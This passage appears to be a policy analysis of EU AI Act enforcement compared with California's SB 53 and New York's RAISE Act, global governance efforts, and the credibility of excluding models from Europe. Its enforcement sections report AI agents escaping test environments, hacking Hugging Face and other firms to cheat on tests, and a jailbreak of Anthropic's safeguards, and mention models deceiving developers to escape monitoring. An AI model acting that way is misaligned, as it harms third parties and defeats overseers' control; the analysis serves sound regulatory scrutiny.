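Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted demanding bills, but African governments don't simply follow Europe. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares the African Union's AI strategy with the Act and finds some shared language but different categories. The strategy groups risks as environmental, system-level, structural, or risks to African values, whereas the EU ranks uses of AI from minimal to unacceptable risk. Okolo and Raji worry that frameworks written elsewhere will be a poor fit for local economies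 and enforcement agencies.

Some countries may also see less need to copy the EU because its law already reaches their companies. Experts told Schwab and colleagues that this is partly why Switzerland has so few rules of its own. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, describe how European customers pass requirements on to African suppliers through contracts, audits and procurement forms. A firm in Lagos that scores borrowers for a European bank may have to document its system even if Nigerian law doesn't require it. If a government considers that enough, the Act's direct reach makes a de jure effect less likely.

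### California and New York

The United States matters more than any other country in the survey because most of the leading developers are there. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced AI models. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California's SB 53 became the country's first enforceable law of this kind when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

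The table compares the Californian and New York laws with the European rules. The European entries on frameworks, incidents and outside testing come from the code, because the AI Act is vaguer on these points.

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who is covered | Providers that offer such a model in the EU | Developers of such models; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
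| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Audit or outside testing | Outside evaluators before release, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
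| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Tarn, the invented model from earlier sections, took 5 x 10^25 operations to train. EU rules classify it as a model with systemic risk, but it falls below the thresholds in both states' laws and in Korea's. The largest developers probably train models above all of these thresholds, so the difference matters mainly for companies just behind them.

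If Tarn were large enough for both state laws to apply, its developer would have to publish its whole safety framework, apart from redactions. The European code doesn't require this. But the developer would probably have had nothing to report in either state when criminals used Tarn to copy an electricity company's customer records, because both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The main types are a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, injury or death resulting from stolen weights or a loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If the developer did break the law, its first fine could be $1 million, compared with up to €300 million in the EU.

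California and New York resemble the EU in leaving developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). But both states' laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines for breaking them. Both laws also cover models that developers use internally, which the European code largely does not. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from these models, by default every three months.

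Legislators weakened both laws before finalizing them. California dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. New York's final version also leaves out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### What the drafting records show

The similarities between these laws and the code don't prove that one came from the other. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it and by September 2024 had appointed a group of experts to propose an alternative. Californian legislators therefore had many of the same ideas before the first draft of the European code came out in November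 2024.

The records do show some European influence on SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "draws inspiration from" SB 1047, the AI Act and the expert group's report. In an earlier version from July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more specific, noting that all three stress flexibility in deciding which models a law should cover. The experts had pointed out that the EU can consider factors other than computation, such as a model's number of users, and that a scientific panel can warn about models below the computation threshold.

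The legislature removed most of this idea, which is the best-documented European contribution to SB 53. California set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered, but the September version only let a state department recommend that the legislature change the definition.

The companies' own practices are the more likely source. The office of Senator Wiener, who sponsored the bill, said it codified voluntary commitments made by developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. New York's legislators likewise wrote into their law that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The European code drew on the same practices, which is enough to explain why the three texts are similar.

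OpenAI tried to get the code recognised in Californian law. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The September bill, however, allowed the state to recognise only federal rules as equivalent.

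OpenAI's request also differs from the lobbying in Bradford's theory, in which companies want their competitors bound by a set of duties. OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set for itself. Companies that operate worldwide may find the code more useful for arguing against new laws than for supporting them.

New York is a documented case of a government copying another's rules, in this case California's. The state first defined large developers by computation. It then amended the law to use California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word. New York also kept some rules of its own, including the 72-hour deadline and a new office that can write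 further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This is close to what Crum's theory of experimentalism predicts.

Other governments have adopted some features of the European rules, but their own rules are much weaker. They use much of the same vocabulary and cover the same subjects, partly because they rely on the same sources, including the G7's Hiroshima Process. Where binding duties on developers exist outside the EU, the fines are too small to worry a large company, and the duties would probably exist without the code.

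### The search for a global agreement

The EU could still spread its approach by treaty. One binding international treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Eight of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey negotiated or signed it, but it covers AI in general and gives them no duties specific to general-purpose models.

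In November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global pact on AI after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that European officials hope a weaker President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress but said it would take time. Virkkunen, her technology commissioner, is pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents such as the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents often cross borders.

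Finland, Norway and others support an international monitoring body, and a separate Canadian proposal would create a Technology Stability Board. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to back the Canadian proposal. Such a board could spread information about dangerous models without any country adopting the EU's rules. It could also pass what the AI Office knows to governments that have no power over developers, if the EU agreed to share it.

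Negotiators who wanted to ban the most dangerous AI capabilities would find little national law to build on. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Of these, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a model can do. One deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition specifies how capable a model must be for the prohibition to apply.

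## How the EU has enforced the rules since August 2026

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions about their general-purpose models but had not fined anyone. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. AI agents from both companies had escaped from tests during the summer and hacked other organisations. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

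### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's mildest power, set out in *Article 91*, is to request information. It can ask for the documents that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

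If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch the testers.

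The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers are often their customers.

The next power is to request changes. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It can also require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The compliance clause doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties, and the risk-reduction clause applies only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". On this wording, the Commission probably can't order a developer to make its test environments safer just because the developer's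 answers to its questions were alarming. It would have to evaluate the model first or restrict its sale. The developer could also offer commitments during talks, which the Commission could make binding.

Finally, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, ignores a request for information, gives misleading information, fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested or refuses access for an evaluation. *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for each: 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Tarn's developer, with a turnover of €10 billion, would therefore risk a fine of up to €300 million for a misleading answer, rather than the €100 million that a 1% maximum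 would allow. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, it would be 30% of a year's turnover, although fines must be proportionate.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

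The Commission normally has five years from the date of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Developers therefore can't expect delays by the Commission to make a case lapse soon.

The proceedings that Bloomberg expects would mean that the Commission was considering a fine. They would not give it new ways to investigate, since it can request information and evaluate models without opening proceedings.

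### The year of dialogue

The duties began a year before these powers did. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts in the meantime. But the Commission didn't announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of the twelve months.

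The AI Office relied instead on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers gave it information and discussed with it how to better assess and reduce risks. The European Commission called these talks "a first tool of choice" and said they would continue, and perhaps intensify, after August.

The Commission's talks with AI companies had mixed results. In May 2026 a Commission spokesman said OpenAI had offered direct access to its newest model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no such offer, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The EU was particularly interested in Anthropic's Mythos because it could carry out cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco later that month to learn more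 about the model and ask for access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* mentions that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access instead of waiting for an offer, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

### The questions since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The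 Commission did not send these questions to the others because it had already been in close contact with them.

A larger group of more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions. Many of the requests therefore followed up on a publicly visible failure, while the questions on safety concerned practices mostly hidden from the public.

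The questions then became more specific:

| When in 2026 | Who received them | What the Commission asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluators, monitoring after release |
| Late August | More than 30 companies | Copyright and summaries of training data |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The summer's hacking incidents and whether they affected organisations in the EU |
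| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in safety and security practices, and whether new models are harder to monitor |

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the October requests on the 9th. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. Also on the 9th, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

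Uuk summarises a report by the news site Rapporteur on the November questions. The question about monitoring is of a new kind because it concerns an industry-wide trend as well as past incidents. Developers supervise agents partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. If this method becomes less reliable, a developer could follow its safety framework exactly and still miss dangerous behaviour.

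The Commission had not publicly followed up with any evaluation, corrective measure or fine by 6 December. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond, Euractiv reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, so the Commission could fine them on that ground only if it showed that an answer was incomplete or misleading.

### The Hugging Face incident

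In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, including its flagship Sol, in a supposedly secure environment. The agent running on them exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. To cheat on the test, it then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls this the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

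Soon after, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, OpenAI agents took over a German website, and the Commission said it had received an incident report and was looking into it (AFP, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Google then reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had found information online and guessed passwords, treating the companies as legitimate targets of the exercise.

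These incidents involve loss of control and cyber offence, two of the code's four specified risks. All three companies have signed the full code. But the Hugging Face case is legally difficult because no customer was using the models and the attack began in a developer's own test.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Legal experts who doubt that the Commission can act rely on this exclusion, since the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it poorly describes a model getting out by accident.

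The Commission could point out that Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from developing a model, wording that would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can also arise months before release, so lawmakers evidently wanted some supervision to start before then.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In that case, investigators would ask whether OpenAI had considered that its models might escape, and whether it had chosen a test environment strong enough to contain them.

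Sol's status as OpenAI's flagship may also matter. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it had duties under Article 55 for that model, and the exclusion for testing before release would be a weaker defence. It is less clear whether this applies to the second model, whose status in July is uncertain.

Tarn, the invented model from earlier sections, illustrates the difference. Its developer notified the Commission on 1 March and released the model on 1 September. Suppose Tarn had escaped from a test that June and hacked a company in Lyon.

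| Situation | Under the Act | What the code adds for a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of Tarn is already on sale, and that version escapes | Article 55 applies | Detailed rules on risk assessment, security and incident reports |
| Tarn escapes in June and goes on sale in September | Disputed for June, but the developer must have dealt with the risk by September | A safety framework by 29 March and a model report that explains why the risk is acceptable |
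| Tarn escapes in June and never goes on sale | Probably outside the Act, unless the developer's internal use counts as placing Tarn on the market | Probably nothing enforceable |

In the second case, the exclusion may only delay the problem. When the developer releases Tarn, it has to justify accepting the risk, which it can hardly do without explaining the escape. The AI Office can then ask what happened in June and whether the developer has fixed it. But a company could avoid this scrutiny by keeping its most dangerous models for its own research, a gap that Papadatos criticised when the code came out.

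The Hugging Face hack happened before the Commission could fine model providers, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for it would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI still hadn't assessed or fixed the weakness after 2 August.

The Commission's decision on whether Article 55 covers a test environment in California also matters outside Europe. A developer can limit an output filter to European users, but a secure test environment can't protect Europeans alone. Any improvement the AI Office obtained under Article 55 would therefore protect companies everywhere, including American companies such as Hugging Face. If the article doesn't apply, the EU has no say over one of the few safety measures that developers can't easily confine to one market.

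### Does the code commit signatories to more?

On paper, the code goes further than the Act. Its commitments on the safety framework, tests during training and holding back a model apply well before release, so a developer that has accepted them cannot easily argue that its tests do not concern the AI Office.

The code still can't extend the Act's scope. Article 101 allows fines for breaking "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", not for breaking the code as such. If a court decided that Article 55 does not cover a test, a signatory that failed to keep its promise to run that test more safely probably would not have broken the law.

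The security commitment also fits the Hugging Face case imperfectly, because it is mainly meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, while OpenAI's models attacked someone else's systems. The commitments on assessing loss of control and cyber offence fit better, but they let the developer choose much of the method. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI's assessment was inadequate, not just that an incident occurred.

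The code would matter more once the Commission had established a breach, because Article 101 requires it to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This presumably favours a company that kept its commitments, but one that ignored them could hardly expect the same leniency.

According to MLex, Meta's models were also involved in one of the hacking incidents that preceded the August requests. Meta hasn't signed the code, so in a case against it the Commission would have to rely on the Act's brief text and whatever Meta has said about its own methods.

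### Who checks what developers say?

Estimates of the AI Office's safety staff range from 36 to 40. Virkkunen said in June that it was 40 out of 140 employees, and Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) has the most detailed numbers, which came from a Commission official: 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

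Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI safety team has less than a quarter of that. Adding the compliance team and all the proposed posts brings the total to 110, but this overstates the staff supervising these models, because some of them also work on other parts of the Act.

If ten developers each released three models with systemic risk a year, the AI Office would receive 30 model reports, plus updates and incident reports. A team of 38 could read them all but repeat only a few of the tests, because a thorough evaluation takes weeks. The staff would also have to negotiate access, learn how each developer's systems work and defend their results against the company's lawyers.

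The scientific panel's 60 members, who have experience in fields such as evaluation and cybersecurity, can help, but they are not extra staff. Most work in universities and sit on the panel in a personal capacity. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

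For now, the AI Office depends heavily on developers' own statements. The November open letter backing Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board identified this as a weakness of the rules for the most advanced models. It called for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about their computation use and evaluation results. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, also produced the estimate of 160 staff, so the letter and the estimate aren't independent evidence that the AI Office is too small. But the concern about relying on developers' statements is reasonable, because a developer that understates its training computation may avoid the stricter tier altogether, and the AI Office would have trouble noticing.

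After the summer's incidents, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed what their own models had done. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that it had no complete count of its own.

The Commission has also opened a secure whistleblower tool, through which people who work with a developer can report violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on a model to complain about its provider. Both could reveal problems that a developer has left out of its reports, but they are less likely to reveal problems the developer hasn't noticed. To find those, the AI Office would need to test models itself.

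### Is dialogue enough?

Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few developers with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained in July that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face hack. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of that month, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but the public learned little about the talks.

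The November letter called for the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The critics argue that developers have less reason to spend more on compliance if the worst consequence of a serious incident is another questionnaire. Their argument doesn't depend on the Commission ordering a leading model's removal, which it probably never would.

The Commission replies that it will start with dialogue and use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient. This order makes sense for a small regulator, because talks are quicker than litigation and a developer that wants to fix a problem can do so without waiting for a decision. It also fits the Act, under which the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after the information it requested proves insufficient.

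The pace so far is not unusual either. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. If the Commission opened cases against OpenAI and Anthropic around the turn of the year, it would be moving at a similar speed with a smaller and less experienced team.

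American pressure could slow enforcement. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Nothing public shows that this has affected the AI Office's decisions. The October and November questions both went to American companies, although questions are much less provocative than fines.

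The case for relying on dialogue has weakened since the summer. The Commission talked to OpenAI and Anthropic in July, found their voluntary documents insufficient, sent formal requests and then asked for more. It could reasonably treat another unsatisfactory answer as grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. That would be a bigger change than opening proceedings, because the AI Office would for the first time use its powers to check a developer's claims against the model itself.

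## Whether the threat of exclusion from the European market is credible

The Commission's strongest sanction is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This threat is credible when it applies to one company's model for a limited time, but much less credible when it applies to all the leading American models, because European companies and governments depend on them. It has almost no force against models that anyone can download or that developers use only internally.

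### What a developer would lose

Suppose an American developer has an annual worldwide turnover of €30 billion and earns a fifth of it, €6 billion, in the EU. Serving European customers costs €3.6 billion a year, which the developer would save by leaving, so Europe adds €2.4 billion a year to its profits. The maximum fine, at 3% of worldwide turnover, is €900 million.

The developer can comply, ignore the rules and risk the fine, or leave Europe. If a fine is the only penalty, complying is cheaper than taking the risk when

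**cost of complying < probability of the fine × €900 million**

If compliance costs a developer €50 million a year, a 6% chance of the maximum fine is enough to make complying worthwhile. If compliance costs €300 million, the chance has to be above 33%. If it costs more than €900 million, the developer would save money by paying the maximum fine every year. Leaving the European market is never the cheapest option, because even a fine that was certain would cost much less than losing the European profits.

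Now suppose that the Commission also keeps an offender off the market for a year. Being caught then costs €3.3 billion, and the developer's best choice often changes:

| Yearly cost of complying | Penalty | 5% chance of penalty | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | Fine | Risk it | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| | Fine and exclusion | Comply | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| €300 million | Fine | Risk it | Risk it | Comply | Comply |
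| | Fine and exclusion | Risk it | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| €1 billion | Fine | Risk it | Risk it | Risk it | Risk it |
| | Fine and exclusion | Risk it | Risk it | Comply | Comply |
| €3 billion | Fine | Risk it | Risk it | Risk it | Risk it |
| | Fine and exclusion | Risk it | Risk it | Risk it | Leave |

Complying with the code probably costs the leading developers little, since they were already doing much of what it requires. For them, a modest chance of a fine is reason enough to comply. The EU needs the threat of exclusion mainly to enforce expensive demands, such as retraining a model or delaying the release of a flagship model for months.

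A year's exclusion is a severe assumption, though, because the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a particular model, and developers replace their leading models every few months. If the withdrawn model brought in half of the developer's European profits and its replacement arrived after three months, the developer would lose €300 million, a third of the maximum fine. Exclusion is a much larger threat if the replacement has the same fault and the Commission blocks it too.

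The result also depends on the share of a developer's turnover that comes from the EU. With the same profit margin of 40%, a developer that earned 5% of its turnover there would lose profits worth 2% of its total turnover by leaving. This loss is smaller than the maximum fine of 3%, so the developer would rather leave than pay such a fine every year. The break-even point is an EU share of 7.5%, whatever the developer's size.

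Leaving the European market also costs less for a developer that is short of computing power. If it could use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere and recover three quarters of the lost profit, leaving would cost €600 million instead of €2.4 billion. It would then prefer leaving to complying with rules that cost more than €600 million, provided it expected the Commission to punish it for staying and ignoring them.

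### What Europe would lose

European customers buy most of their cloud computing from three American companies. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) put the European market at €61 billion in 2024, with 70% going to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. European providers had more than tripled their revenue since 2017, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29% to 15%. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each had 2% of the market.

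Replacing these suppliers would be slow. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed law on cloud and AI infrastructure, describes how long contracts, proprietary data formats and charges for moving data out lock customers in. More than half of EU businesses, and over 80% of large ones, bought cloud services in 2025. The EU had 20% of the world's data centre capacity, against 42% in the United States. The Commission wants European providers to have 30% of the market by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Meeting that target would still leave foreign companies with most of the market.

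Europe also depends on foreign companies for advanced models, since its own developers produce few large ones. An earlier EU risk assessment listed reliance on a few foreign developers of frontier AI as a significant vulnerability of Europe's AI sector. Mistral, the best-known European alternative, has warned that a shortage of data centres could hold back AI development in Europe. The EU is also not trying very hard to close the gap in frontier models. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the Commission now favours industrial uses of AI over building its own high-performance models.

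### Can a dependent customer punish its supplier?

The argument against the threat's credibility is that if the Commission withdrew a leading American model, the first to suffer would be the European banks, hospitals and software companies that had built products on it. Their competitors in America and Asia would keep the model. National governments would hear complaints within days and pass them on to Brussels. The Commission can foresee this, so it will hesitate to act. Developers can foresee the hesitation, so they will put the chance of exclusion close to zero and ignore any rule that costs them more than the fine they expect.

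According to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking the American company Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. A regulator that has to ask for access as a favour is in a weak position to threaten a ban, although the Commission has since gained the power to demand access for an evaluation.

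The counterargument is that developers need European customers too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earned about €43 billion from the European cloud market in 2024, according to Synergy. The Commission can't take away most of that revenue by having a model withdrawn, but the three companies also develop models or sell other developers' models through their clouds, so they have a lot to lose from a wider conflict with the EU. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) records that non-European providers "repeatedly stressed" during the industry consultation on its cloud proposal that they wanted an open European market, including for government contracts.

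The dependence argument also overlooks the difference between losing one American supplier, which Europe could probably manage, and losing all of them, which would be very hard. Suppose European customers pay the invented developer €6 billion a year for models that are worth €15 billion to them. If a competitor sells a model nine tenths as useful at the same price, a ban costs these customers €1.5 billion a year, plus the cost of switching. If the EU bans every American model and the best substitute is half as useful, they lose €7.5 billion a year, and the other developers' customers also lose money.

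Companies can usually switch models more easily than they can move their data and software to another cloud, so dependence on American clouds is a poor measure of dependence on any one model. Competitors would also gladly take on an excluded developer's customers. Both facts make a ban on one developer more credible, but only while its competitors comply. If several large developers broke the same rule, the Commission could hardly ban one and leave the others alone, and banning them all would be very expensive.

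Exclusion does less harm to Europe if the Commission acts early, because few businesses depend on a model in its first week, while thousands may have built on it after six months. The Commission could also restrict only the most dangerous uses, or accept binding commitments from the developer in talks before it requests a measure. These milder steps are more credible than a full recall, but they also hurt the developer less.

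### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it can also decide which models Europeans get. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

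The US government based the order on its export control powers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of this kind. The government did not publish the order's text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same vulnerabilities.

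Nine days before the order, the European Commission warned in its cloud proposal that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could disrupt services in Europe. European governments had no say in the order or in the terms on which it ended. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, says the company was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos for its international partners.

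The episode weakens the EU's position, because the Commission can't promise a developer secure access to Europe in return for compliance. If the invented developer sees a one-in-four chance that Washington will stop its European sales for the year, its expected profit from Europe falls from €2.4 billion to €1.8 billion, and the threat of losing that market weakens by a quarter.

This case also shows how effective exclusion can be. In under three weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to build a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic then relaunched Fable worldwide with the filter, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often. So far there is no equally clear case of a developer changing a safeguard worldwide because of the European code.

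The Commission would find this hard to repeat. The American order stopped all of Anthropic's sales of the two models, while the EU could stop only those in Europe. The US government also has power over Anthropic because the company's offices and most senior staff are in the United States. And since Fable had been on sale for only three days, its withdrawal provides little evidence of how European businesses would cope with losing a model they had used for months.

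### The threat of trade retaliation

Even if Europe could do without a particular model, the US government could make a ban expensive in other ways. Several of its threats in the summer of 2026 concerned European digital policy:

- In June President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
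- On 21 July Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported that members of Congress wanted a formal investigation of the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms.
- On 24 July, a day after the Commission fined Google €890 million, Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU.

The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the United States considers unjustifiable or discriminatory. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that the White House had used the same law the day before to announce double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries, so the threat was credible. Such investigations typically take up to a year, according to World Commerce Review.

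None of these threats was about the AI Act, but they matter for its enforcement because retaliatory tariffs would hurt European car makers and wine growers rather than the people who decide to enforce the law. Those businesses would know exactly what they had lost. Removing a dangerous model might prevent an accident or attack, but no one could be sure that one would have happened otherwise. National governments are therefore likely to hear more from exporters than from the people a ban protects.

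Marco Perugini argues in World Commerce Review that this puts Europe in a double bind, because it loses control over its rules if it postpones them and suffers consequences if it enforces them. He concedes that it's impossible to tell from public sources how much American pressure contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules. The Google fine also suggests that threats don't simply stop enforcement, since the Commission imposed it despite what Trump described as consistent warnings about such fines.

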